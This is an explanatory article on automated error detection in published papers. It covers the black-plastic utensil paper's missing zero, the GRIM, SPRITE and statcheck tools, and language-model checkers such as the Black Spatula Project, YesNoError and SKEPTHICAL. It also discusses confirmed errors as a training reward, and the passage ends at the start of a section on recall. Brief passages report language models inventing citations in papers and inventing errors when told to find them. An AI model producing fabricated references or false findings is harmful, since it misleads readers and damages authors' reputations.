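# Automated detection of errors in published papers as a verification signal

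## What is automated error detection, and why consider it as a training signal?

Automated error detection is the use of software to find mistakes in scientific papers, such as a wrong sum, a proof step that does not follow, or a table that contradicts the text. Programs with fixed rules have done a little of this work for years. Since late 2024, several projects have tried large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can read a whole paper and describe what looks wrong with it. Most of these projects aim to reduce errors in the scientific literature, but error detection might also help train AI systems. Developers already train these systems on mathematics and programming by checking their answers automatically. Few such checks exist for research, and confirmed errors in papers might supply some.

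### The black-plastic paper

In October 2024, *Chemosphere* published Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's *From e-waste to living space*, a study of black plastic household goods. The authors screened 203 products sold in the United States, including spatulas, toys and sushi trays, for bromine, which can indicate certain flame retardants. They then analysed the products with the most bromine and found flame retardants in 85% of them, which appeared to come from recycled electronics. They also estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (ng) a day of one retardant, BDE-209.

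To give that figure some meaning they set it beside the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a daily intake unlikely to carry any health risk. The dose is 7,000 ng per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 60 kg:

7,000 × 60 = 420,000 ng per day

The paper gave the reference dose as 42,000, leaving off a zero, so the estimated intake came to 83% of the reference dose instead of 8%. Joe Schwarcz of McGill University pointed out the missing zero in an article for the McGill Office for Science and Society, *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2024) confirmed the error that December. It changed the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose to say that it "remains an order of magnitude lower".

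They added that the slip "does not affect the overall conclusion of the paper". Two of the three authors work for Toxic-Free Future, an advocacy group that explained the reasoning in *Study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025). The study tested whether flame retardants from electronics end up in household goods, and found that they do. The comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusion. Stuart Harrad, an environmental chemist whose earlier experiments supplied the exposure formula, expressed a similar view in Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, calling the remaining findings "perfectly plausible".

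A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen utensils* (2024), disagrees. It argues that if the printed figure had been 8% and the true one 80%, the group would presumably have called the tenfold difference a big deal instead of saying that its recommendations stayed the same. The post accepts that the advice to an individual cook might still hold after the correction. But the urgency of a policy depends on the size of the risk, and the correction reduced the estimated risk by a factor of ten.

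Both positions are sound because they concern different claims. The finding of contamination didn't depend on the multiplication, though the case for alarm depended on it considerably more. Everyone, including the authors, agrees that the calculation is wrong, but they still disagree about how much the error matters.

The intake estimate was wrong as well as the multiplication. Scientific American still described the estimate as correct in December 2024, but seven months later the authors withdrew it in a second correction, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2025). They had misread the exposure formula, and the intake should have been 7,900 ng a day, which is under 2% of the reference dose. This time the wrong number had appeared in the abstract, so the earlier defence does not cover it, though the authors again held that their core findings were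 unchanged.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm the first mistake. Confirming the second requires the 2018 study that the formula came from and a decision about which utensils to include in the estimate. The authors included four of nine, leaving out two peelers that should never touch hot oil and three utensils whose BDE-209 was too low to measure. They describe the result as a worst case, and another chemist could reasonably choose differently.

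### Kinds of error

The kitchenware paper contains an arithmetic error (the multiplication) and a flawed method (the misread formula, which gives a wrong answer even when the arithmetic is correct). It also omits a full discussion of the exposure estimate's limitations, and the authors say in the second correction that they regret this.

A statistical reporting error is a number that cannot be right given the numbers around it, such as a p-value that does not follow from the test result beside it. The term also covers using a test that does not suit the data. A contradiction between text and table is simpler. The two give different values for the same quantity, so a reader can see without outside knowledge that one must be wrong.

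An error of derivation is a step in a mathematical argument that does not follow. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, gives an example from his own work. He had wondered about a subtle calculation in the last section of a 2023 paper he co-authored, so he asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the paper. The model found an error in the proof of Theorem 17, which misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, and he confirmed the error.

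Errors also include false or missing references. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, told Nature (2026) that he had found a citation to himself that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the citation named *Nature* as the journal, and the identifier did not lead to the preprint. He suspected that a language model had made it up. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on a study of 2.5 million papers that found fake references in nearly 3,000 of them.

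The available tallies cannot establish how common each kind of error is, because of how researchers compiled them. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 errors from 83 papers. Of these, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated figures, 18 were mismatches between text, tables and figures, 4 concerned statistical reporting, 3 were mislabelled materials and 2 concerned the set-up of an experiment. But they kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that a reader could identify from the paper alone, and they removed some of the duplicated figures, which would otherwise have dominated the collection. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a language-model checker over 2,500 papers on AI, and 54% of the mistakes it reported were mathematical, but they had instructed it not to assess experimental design.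 Flawed methods and omissions are rare in both collections partly because the researchers excluded most of them.

Errors differ in severity as well as kind. A substantive error is one that could change a result or its interpretation, unlike an inconsequential slip such as a wrong equation number. Bianchi and colleagues use the term slightly more broadly, to include mistakes that would confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way.

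### Counting hits and misses

A checker is the system that looks for errors. A flag is its claim that a particular passage contains one, and a witness is the evidence that lets someone else confirm the flag. For the missing zero in the kitchenware paper, the witness is one line of multiplication.

Suppose that a checker reads a batch of papers containing 1,000 statements, of which 40 are wrong. The counts below are invented.

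| | Wrong statements | Correct statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 912 | 928 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real errors, here 24 of 72, or 33%. The false-flag share is what remains, 48 of 72, or 67%. Recall is the share of the errors present that the checker flags: 24 of 40, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the checker flags anyway, 48 of 960, which is 5%. (One can also count it by paper, as the share of correct papers that attract a flag.)

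A checker that wrongly flags only one correct statement in twenty can still be wrong in two flags out of three, because correct statements are so much more common than wrong ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, falls further as the papers get better. If a batch has 10 wrong statements in 1,000, the same checker, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, will raise about 6 true flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of about 11%.

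Published figures do not always include this information. heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, relaying a report in *Nature*, puts the "rate of false alarms" at around ten percent for the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort, without specifying what it is a share of. In the invented batch, a false-flag share of 10% would mean about 7 wrong flags among 72, while a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean 96 wrong flags.

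Recall is also hard to measure, because computing it requires knowing every error in a paper, and nobody does. Researchers get around this in two ways. Bianchi and colleagues planted mistakes in copies of papers and counted how many their checker caught. Son and colleagues used natural errors, which scientists had made in their own papers and later admitted. Planted errors give an exact count but may not resemble the mistakes that scientists really make.

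The two groups also measure precision differently. Son and colleagues treat their list of admitted errors as complete, so they count a flag as false even if it identifies a real error missing from the list, which they consider highly unlikely. Bianchi and colleagues had people judge each flag. The same checker could score lower by the first method, and a comparison of the two papers' figures has to allow for that.

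### Training by reward

Much recent training of language models works by trial and reward. The model answers a question, writing out its reasoning, and a program compares the answer with the known correct one. The program gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make text similar to its rewarded responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Over many thousands of questions, the model earns the reward more often. The procedure needs only a dependable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

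That requirement is stricter than it sounds. *PaperSearchQA* describes training a model to answer questions from biomedical abstracts, and much of the effort went into making the questions checkable.

Every question in *PaperSearchQA* (2026) has a single named thing as its answer, such as RB1, the gene whose mutation causes childhood retinoblastoma. The reward program accepts that name or a listed synonym. The paper excludes true-or-false questions because a model can guess them correctly half the time, and training would reinforce whatever bad reasoning came before the lucky guess.

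Mathematics and programming suit this method well. A competition problem has a known answer, and a programmer can write tests that a piece of code must pass. Most research questions have no such check, because nobody has answered them yet. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* points out that breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science can rest on reasoning alone. Checking a claim about how much flame retardant leaches from a spatula into hot oil requires a laboratory. Even in mathematics, automatic checks cover only problems with known answers and proofs in a formal language that a computer can verify. The faulty proof of Theorem 17 was in ordinary mathematical prose, and it stayed in print for about three years.

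Confirmed errors might supply part of the missing reward, assuming a specific error is easier to verify than the quality of a whole paper. This proposal has two versions, which require the checker to do different things.

In one version, the reward trains the checker itself. The model reads a paper and flags possible errors, earning reward for flags that hold up and losing some for those that do not. If it only had to say whether the paper contains an error, it could again earn reward by guessing, so it would have to name the passage and explain what is wrong with it. A separate second-stage check would then test each flag before it counts, for example by rerunning a calculation or asking an expert.

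In the other version, the reward goes to a producer, the system that does the research or writes the paper. A checker reads what the producer writes, and each confirmed error lowers the producer's reward. The checker's mistakes therefore directly affect what the producer learns. With the invented counts above and no second-stage check, the producer would lose reward for 48 correct statements but not for 16 wrong ones.

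A second-stage check could remove many of the false flags, but it cannot find errors that the checker never flagged. If a producer in training had written the kitchenware paper, a checker that verified the arithmetic would have caught the error in the 42,000 figure, and training would have discouraged similar mistakes. The checker would have missed the error in the 34,700 figure unless it had also read the 2018 study and noticed that the producer had misread the study's formula.

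## Which errors can fixed rules detect?

Some errors, like the missing zero in the kitchenware paper, are plain arithmetic. When the arithmetic is regular enough, a short program can redo it for thousands of papers without a language model. The best-known programs check only a few kinds of number, and researchers have used them mostly in psychology. But any reader can check each flag by repeating the calculation, and few of the flags from language-model checkers are as easy to confirm.

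### Impossible averages

The simplest of these tools is GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, which Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced in *The GRIM Test*. Suppose that 28 people each rate something from 1 to 7 in whole numbers. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 28. A paper gives the mean as 5.19. The two nearest totals are 145 and 146:

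145 / 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

No total gives a mean of 5.19, so the paper has an error in the mean, the number of people, or the description of how they answered.

The mean of n whole numbers must be a multiple of 1/n. A mean with two decimal places can end in 100 different ways, but 28 people can produce only 28 of them, so a mean that is wrong at random has a 72% chance of failing the test. The test weakens as n grows, and from 100 people upwards every two-decimal mean is possible. Scales with several questions also weaken it. If each of the 28 people answers four questions and the paper averages all the answers, the mean comes from 112 whole numbers. A mean of 5.19, which is impossible with 28 answers, is then possible (581 / 112 = 5.1875), and someone who overlooks the extra questions will wrongly flag it as an error.

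Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals but could test only 71. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. Finding out what went wrong in an article usually takes the original data, which is hard to get. Brown and Heathers asked for 21 data sets and received nine, according to *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018).

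That second paper presents SPRITE, a program that works backwards from a summary to data that might have produced it. The user enters the mean, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread), the sample size, and the lowest and highest values allowed. SPRITE generates a sample with the right mean, then repeatedly picks two values, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. This changes the spread but not the mean, and the program stops when the spread matches the published one. The resulting data set is possible but may be very different from the real one. Because the search is random, a failure to find a data set does not prove that none exists. Other programs, including Jung's *unsum* (2025), list every possible data set, but this can take far longer.

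Heathers and colleagues applied SPRITE to a study of whether schoolchildren eat more vegetables when the vegetables have attractive names. In one group, 45 children took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. SPRITE could match these figures only if the maximum per child was at least 41 carrots, and with a maximum of 41, nearly every child took either none or 41. The reported figures were mathematically possible. A later correction explained that the carrots were "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, and changed the children's ages and every mean in the table.

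Another paper from the same laboratory had a contradiction that a reader could find without software. It gave men's mean rating of steak as a comfort food as 3.2 out of 5, but elsewhere reported that 77% of the men had rated it 4 or 5. The lowest possible mean would then be about 3.3, with all of those men choosing 4 and all the others choosing 1, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The carrot case is weaker evidence, because someone has to judge how many carrots a child would plausibly take, and Heathers and colleagues themselves call SPRITE "risky to use in isolation".

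### Recomputing p-values

Psychology papers usually support a claim with a statistical test, which they print in a form like this:

t(28) = 2.20, p = .036

The 2.20 is the test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from what one would expect if there were no effect. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below .05. The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine p, so a program can recalculate it and check the reported value.

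The program statcheck checks p-values automatically, as Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. It converts the paper to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recomputes each p-value, and compares it with the printed one. A mismatch counts as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on opposite sides of .05.

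| Printed result | Recomputed p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .036 | .036 | Consistent |
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .026 | .036 | Inconsistency: significant either way |
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .063 | .036 | Gross inconsistency: the printed p is not significant, the recomputed one is |

The comparison in statcheck allows for rounding. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, the recomputed p-value is .055, which looks like an error. But the 2.0 could be 2.05 rounded down, which would give a p-value of .0498, so statcheck doesn't flag it.

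Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It found 258,105 results it could check, in 16,695 of the articles. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency, and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency that might have altered a statistical conclusion. Articles with a gross inconsistency made up 7% of all those scanned. Of the p-values checked, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

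The gross errors affected 1.56% of the p-values that authors had presented as significant and 0.97% of those presented as nonsignificant. Authors may have rounded in their own favour or checked welcome results less carefully. Or they may have erred equally in both directions, and journals preferred to publish the papers with significant results. The scan cannot distinguish between these explanations.

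### The dispute over accuracy

The developers first tested statcheck on 49 papers that other researchers had already checked by hand. The program extracted 775 of the 1,148 results in the manual check, or 67.5%. Most of those it missed were in tables or had another number between the test statistic and the p-value. It marked 56 results as inconsistent. Eleven of these were p-values printed as .000, which the manual check had accepted but the developers count as errors because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. The program also did not account for 11 corrections for multiple testing. If these two differences explain all the disagreement with the manual check, 11 of the 56 flags (about 20%) were false, or 22 (nearly 40%) if p = .000 is considered acceptable.

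Corrections for multiple testing became the main subject of dispute. A researcher who runs several tests has several chances of a fluke, and a common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, the .036 in the example becomes .108. If an author correctly prints t(28) = 2.20, p = .108, the program flags a gross inconsistency. It flags nothing if the author should have made the correction but printed .036. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, called the program's inability to handle corrected p-values an important flaw. Böschen (2024) raises the problem of missing corrections in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*.

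Nuijten and colleagues had expected statistical corrections to matter little, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". After a mass posting of statcheck reports on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, they defended the program in Retraction Watch's *Statcheck response* (2016), pointing out that their publications had clearly stated its shortcomings. In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2017) found that corrections were more common than they had thought but did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies. Schmidt's objection therefore weakens any single flag more than it weakens the finding that inconsistencies are common. An author who receives a flag still has to rule out a correction as the cause.

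One-sided tests cause a smaller problem. A one-sided test counts only departures in the direction the researcher predicted, which halves the p-value if the prediction is right, here from .036 to .018. The program assumes tests are two-sided, but it will accept .018 if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article. This rule is crude because a passing mention of a one-sided test can make the program miss a real error elsewhere. If the effect goes against the prediction, the correct one-sided value is .982, and the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, acknowledges that statcheck will wrongly flag it.

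In the 2017 study, recall ranged from 85.3% to 100%, depending on settings and assumptions, and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 4%. Overall accuracy, the share of results classified correctly, was 96.2% to 99.9%, which is the figure Nuijten (2018) gave in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because only 4.3% of the results in the manual check were inconsistent, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 95.7% of the time.

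These figures also leave out the results that statcheck failed to extract. The statcheck website accordingly gives the accuracy for "classifying extracted results". Böschen's earlier *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that statcheck extracted 648 of the 1,120 results in the developers' comparison set, or 57.9%. Nuijten and colleagues saw no sign that errors were rarer or more common in the results that the program could not read. If errors are equally common in both groups, recall over all the errors in the papers would be 57.9% of the published figure, or between 49% and 58%. Schmidt recalculated it from the developers' own results and got 52%, as Böschen reports. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mostly about whether to divide by all the errors or only those in extracted results. The lower figure is the relevant one for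 estimating how many inconsistent results in a paper will go unnoticed.

Böschen then tested statcheck on 187 short strings of text containing test results. The program missed a result if a semicolon replaced the comma before the p-value. It also mistook many unfamiliar statistics for chi-square. It did this with 43 of 52 strings labelled with single letters, such as A(12) = .3, and recomputed their p-values accordingly. A false flag like this is worse than a missed result, because the recomputed p-value has nothing to do with the test.

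But Böschen, who wrote a competing extraction program, made up the strings himself. They show which formats fail, but not how often authors use them. In the 2015 data, statcheck's developers found 173 results labelled t2 or F2 that it had misclassified as chi-square, or 0.07% of all results. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to detect errors. That seems too strong for authors checking their own manuscripts, who can see which results it skipped, and he concedes that the limits may matter little to those who follow the APA format strictly. The objection is stronger outside psychology. The method can work only in a field with "a very specific reporting standard", as Nuijten wrote in Retraction Watch's *Making error detection easier* (2015), and few journals in other social sciences use the APA's.

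### Which number is wrong, and what consistency leaves open

A correct flag shows that the reported numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who means to write F(2,56) = 12.03, p < .001 but types 1.203. The program recomputes p from the mistyped statistic, gets a value far above .05, and marks a gross inconsistency, even though the reported p-value and the conclusion are correct. In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, Nuijten explained that the developers "had to choose a number to recalculate". They chose p, but the mistake could as easily be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom, and without the data it is often impossible to tell which.

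Statcheck also cannot distinguish a test of a paper's main hypothesis from a routine check that participants understood their instructions. A gross inconsistency is therefore only a possible substantive error. The one-in-eight figure counts papers where a conclusion might have changed, and nobody has checked all 2,150 of them to see how many did.

A paper can pass all these checks and still be unsound. Its p-value may be calculated correctly but come from a test that did not suit the data, or from a biased sample. Someone who invents a data set and analyses it with ordinary software will report means and p-values that are consistent with each other.

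None of the three tools would have caught either mistake in the kitchenware paper, because neither mistake involved a mean of whole numbers or a significance test. A rule that multiplies 7,000 by 60 is easy to write, but the program would first have to identify from ordinary sentences that 7,000 was a dose per kilogram, 60 was a body weight, and 42,000 was meant to be their product. Recalculation alone would not have revealed the other mistake, a misread exposure formula.

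## How do language-model projects scan a paper?

A language model can work out from ordinary sentences which numbers belong together, so it can catch errors that fixed rules miss, such as the missing zero in the kitchenware paper. According to FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers*, AI experts Ethan Mollick and Nick Gibb posted that a prompt as simple as "carefully check the math in this paper" could find that error, though not every time. The error was already public when they posted, so anyone trying the prompt knew what the answer should be.

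Scanning thousands of papers with unknown errors takes more than one prompt. The first two public projects to try it were the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError, a venture that pays for its scans with its own cryptocurrency. A typical system converts the file, prompts one or more models, merges their answers, rechecks the flagged errors, rates their severity and passes them to a person. Any of these steps can introduce a mistake or lose a real error.

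### Converting the file

Most papers come as PDFs. A PDF records where each character sits on the page but often not which column a number belongs to, so software has to reconstruct the tables and formulas. If a table gives the effect of a treatment as −0.42 and the conversion loses the minus sign, the converted table shows a rise where the text describes a fall, and the checker flags a contradiction that isn't in the paper. A number that slips into the next column can likewise make a correct total look wrong. Conversion can also hide a real error by dropping the figure that contains it.

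The Black Spatula Project advises its volunteers to work from LaTeX where they can. LaTeX, the code in which many mathematicians and physicists write their papers, keeps formulas intact. For PDFs, one volunteer suggests using the program Grobid for the text and references, but warns against using it for mathematics, tables or figures.

YesNoError's *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, a dashboard with entries from February 2025, flagged a study of diet soda for "residual LaTeX syntax" around a trademark sign. Such code is normally invisible in a published article, so the software that converted the article probably added it. Another flag concerned the drug NLY01, which appeared in places as "NLYO1", with the letter O instead of a zero. Character-recognition software often makes that mistake, although the authors may have typed it themselves.

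### Prompts, merging and second looks

According to Elizabeth Gibney's 2025 report in *Nature*, quoted by the blogger lennxa in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, both projects then use a long prompt to tell a reasoning model what it is looking at and which kinds of error to find. The model may read the paper several times, looking for a different kind of error each time or cross-checking earlier results. This costs between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper.

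The wording of the prompt can change what a model does as well as what it looks for. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, gave astrophysics papers to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs. When they asked for a referee report with a one-sentence prompt, it read each paper and replied without running any code. When they gave it long instructions on what to check, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts. A model told to find errors may also report some in a paper that has none.

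When a project has models read a paper several times, another model usually merges the resulting lists of suspected errors. The merged report may count an error twice if that model doesn't recognise two descriptions of it, or omit an error if the model treats two different ones as the same. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they have all read the same faulty conversion of the paper, because a minus sign lost in the conversion will mislead them all.

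A second-stage check has the same weakness unless it goes back to the original file, and it can also discard a real error. Some designs save money by screening papers with a cheap model and sending only the suspicious ones to an expensive model. In a podcast interview, ChainStories' *How I built a multi million dollar startup in 24 hours* (2025), YesNoError founder Matt Schlicht said his team was experimenting with this. The expensive model can remove false flags, but it can't catch errors in papers that the cheap one wrongly passed, because it never receives them.

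The severity rating is harder to check than the flag. Confirming the missing zero takes one multiplication, but the authors and their critics still disagree about how much it matters. A wrong rating may hide an important error among spelling mistakes or waste an expert's time on a minor one.

The flag then goes to a subject expert, who may have to look up other studies to confirm it. A reviewer in a hurry may accept a plausible explanation without checking those studies. Steve Newman, founder of the Black Spatula Project, told *Nature* that finding such experts was the project's greatest bottleneck.

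### The Black Spatula Project

Newman, an entrepreneur in San Francisco, started the project by posting that someone should try the simple prompt on a large number of papers. By early 2025 it had about eight active developers and hundreds of volunteer advisers, and had analysed around 500 papers, according to Gibney's report, as excerpted in *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2025). Joaquin Gulloso, an independent AI researcher who helped to coordinate the project, called the errors found so far "a huge list".

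The volunteers were still comparing methods at that point. According to heise online, they collected papers with known errors, tried different prompts on them with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and stored the outputs. The project's page also directs them to WithdrarXiv, a collection of papers that their authors withdrew from the preprint server arXiv.

The project's only accuracy figure comes from Gulloso. In the passage that lennxa quotes, the system "is wrong about an error around 10% of the time". This wording suggests that about 10% of flags are false, which means a precision of about 90%. The phrase "rate of false alarms" in the heise online article left this unclear. But the passage omits the number of flags, who judged them and which papers they came from. If some of those papers were chosen because they were faulty, precision on ordinary papers would probably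 be lower, since they contain fewer real errors.

lennxa considers the 10% a small problem. If a scan of 100,000 papers produces 100 flags and 10 are false, experts have to examine 100 papers instead of 100,000. This is a good argument for using a checker to decide what to read, provided that the 10% really is a share of the flags.

The Black Spatula Project set out to measure how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which combination of model and prompt works best. In May 2026 its page still listed these as open questions, gave no results, and recommended models from late 2024. The public scanning effort looks dormant, though work may have continued in the chat groups the page links to.

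### YesNoError

Schlicht saw the online discussion of the kitchenware paper and says he built a first version of YesNoError within 24 hours. He reasoned that no business would pay to check the whole scientific literature, so he launched a cryptocurrency token to fund the work. CoinDesk's *yesnoerror* dates the launch to 19 December 2024. BeInCrypto's *Experts Reveal How AI and DeSci Can Reshape Science Forever* describes the project's plan to let token holders vote on which research the system should scan first.

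The first version took new preprints from arXiv and looked mainly for mathematical errors. It read the web version of each paper without the images, so it could not check graphs or diagrams. Later, according to heise online, the project claimed to run several agents on each paper in parallel. An agent here is a copy of the model set up for one job, such as finding calculation errors. The project said it had trained its agents on synthetic data. A language model then combined the agents' results.

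Schlicht's evidence for the system's accuracy comes from emails. He told ChainStories that the first version had read almost 10,000 papers and found mathematical errors in more than 100. He wrote to authors about the errors in about a hundred of these papers. Ninety per cent replied, he said, and almost all of them confirmed the error. If that is right, precision on those flags was near 90% even if every unanswered flag was false.

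But he gave no exact counts, and in the interview he did not say how serious the errors were. An author who thanks someone for spotting an error may mean a misprint. The emails also covered only mathematical flags from the first version, so they can't be used to judge the later agents or to estimate recall.

The one false flag he described involved a paper that discussed a mistake in someone else's paper and quoted the faulty mathematics. The system found the mistake but attributed it to the wrong authors. Rerunning the calculation would have confirmed the flag, because the quoted calculation was wrong.

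Schlicht told *Nature* that the system had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months. The YesNoError dashboard shows a slightly later total of 40,318 papers, with 1,333 (3.3%) flagged. The figures below add up to more than the flagged total because a paper can have several kinds of issue.

| Kind of issue | Papers |
|---|---|
| Writing | 1,256 |
| Discrepancy | 532 |
| Methodology | 389 |
| Interpretation | 241 |
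| Mathematics | 180 |
| Figures | 17 |

Writing issues appear in 94% of the flagged papers. The dashboard's examples include changes of tense and misspelt drug names, which are rarely substantive errors. Mathematical issues, the only kind that Schlicht had checked with authors, appear in fewer than one in seven.

In August 2025 the project opened a public beta that narrowed its scope to new papers in AI and computer science. *YesNoError Enters Public Beta To Audit And Analyze AI Research Papers* (2025) describes a service that processed more than 500 papers a day and offered summaries and practical applications alongside its audits. The project's token then had a total market value of about $7.7 million, which CoinDesk later listed at about $180,000. In March 2026 Meta hired the project's founders, Schlicht and his partner Ben Parr, when it took over another of their ventures, Moltbook, a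 social network for AI agents (Fortune, 2026). These changes don't prove that scanning has stopped.

Neither project appears to have published an accuracy test that outsiders could repeat, as Bianchi and colleagues later did for their GPT-5 Correctness Checker.

### Flags in public

YesNoError listed flagged papers on its website before anyone had verified many of the flags. Some researchers worried about the rate of false positives and the damage to reputations, according to Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers*. Psychologists had argued earlier about similar concerns over the mass posting of statcheck reports. A statcheck flag comes with a recalculated p-value that the author can dispute, but some of YesNoError's flags are matters of judgement, such as a complaint that a mouse experiment lacked a control group, and these take longer to answer.

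Schlicht replied that he did not want to say "gotcha" to scientists, and that verification would follow. YesNoError had arranged for reviewers from ResearchHub, an online platform that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, to check each error it found. This does not fully answer the objection, because a false flag can harm an author before a reviewer checks it. Checking every flagged paper on the dashboard would also have required more than 1,300 expert reviews.

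The Black Spatula Project kept its findings private and wrote to the authors directly. This protects people from false accusations but also prevents outsiders from testing the 10% figure. Both projects said they would prefer authors to run the tools before submission and journals to run them before publication. A false flag would then take an author a few minutes to deal with and cause no embarrassment.

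### From opinion to calculation

In both projects, the model's flags went unchecked until a person examined them. SKEPTHICAL, a reviewing system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, first tests some of its flags mechanically. Its four modules run in parallel.

| Module | What tests the flag | What the test can confirm | What remains a model's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computer algebra and unit checks | Two sides of an equation are unequal or have incompatible units | Whether the authors started from the right equation |
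| Numbers | Python code | A total, percentage or repeated value does not match | Any problem outside eleven set kinds of check |
| Citations | A model reading the cited paper | Nothing mechanically, but a reader can open the same paper | Whether the cited paper supports the claim |
| General issues | Several language models | Nothing mechanically | The whole flag |

In the mathematics module, a model extracts the paper's central equations and writes a test for each. A model from a different company compares the test with the printed equation and may catch a misread sign or exponent. A computer-algebra program, the Wolfram Engine, then checks whether the two sides are equal and also tests them with ten sets of random values for the symbols. If a derivation replaces (a + b)² with a² + b², for instance, setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives 25 on one side and 13 on the other. Anyone can repeat that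 calculation to confirm the error. A separate program checks units and would reject an equation that sets a distance equal to a speed.

A derivation can be correct at every step and still start from a wrong formula. SKEPTHICAL therefore has a model compare each borrowed formula with its standard form, but the algebra program cannot confirm the model's answer. Flags for mathematical errors were still the least reliable kind across the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested.

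The numbers module takes more precautions against misreading. Two models from different companies read the PDF separately and list statements to check, such as a table row that should add up to a printed total. For each number, they must quote at least eight consecutive words from the passage that contains it. The system keeps only the statements on which both lists agree. A third model then receives the quoted passage, but not the number the others reported, and extracts the number itself. If all three numbers match, ordinary Python code does the arithmetic, and a fixed rule sets the severity.

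This removes many misread or invented numbers but lowers recall somewhat, because a statement that only one model noticed goes into a list of unverified items. Another model reads the whole paper for problems that the arithmetic missed, such as a quantity given different values in distant sections. SKEPTHICAL labels these findings as not mechanically verified and discards any whose supporting quotation does not appear in the paper.

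To check citations, a model selects the most important claims that rely on other papers, up to ten depending on the paper's length. The system downloads the cited papers from arXiv, and another model judges whether each one supports the claim, using only the text provided. A second pass adds up to three claims that look suspicious. The download is compulsory because, when Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code the same access to arXiv, it never retrieved a cited paper.

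Everything else goes to the general module, which covers contradictions, unsupported conclusions and references to figures that do not exist. Two models work through the same checklist, a third merges their reports, and a fourth reads the paper without a checklist. Using models from three companies makes them less likely to all miss the same error. But Zubeldia and colleagues describe no rule that two models must agree before a flag goes into the review, so some flags may come from only one model.

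The kitchenware paper would be a hard test for this system. The unit check would accept 42,000 ng per day, because the units are right. The eleven numerical checks include sums, differences, ratios and percentages, but not products. The algebra program would immediately refute 7,000 × 60 = 42,000, but only if a model extracted it as an equation and sent it to the program. The citations module could catch the misread exposure formula only if it selected that claim from all those in the paper and the 2018 study behind the formula were on arXiv, where few environmental chemists post their work.

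## How many known errors do language models find?

Researchers measure recall on natural errors that authors have admitted, or on errors that the researchers themselves planted in papers that seem sound. In tests between May 2025 and October 2026, the highest recall in each test ranged from 21% to 99%. Some of that variation is due to newer models, but the tests also differed in which errors they included, how many guesses they allowed and what they counted as finding an error.

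### Errors that authors have admitted

Authors admit errors in errata (published corrections), retractions, and the notices they leave when they withdraw a preprint. These errors make good test material because nobody disputes them, but the sample leaves out errors that nobody has noticed or that the authors still deny.

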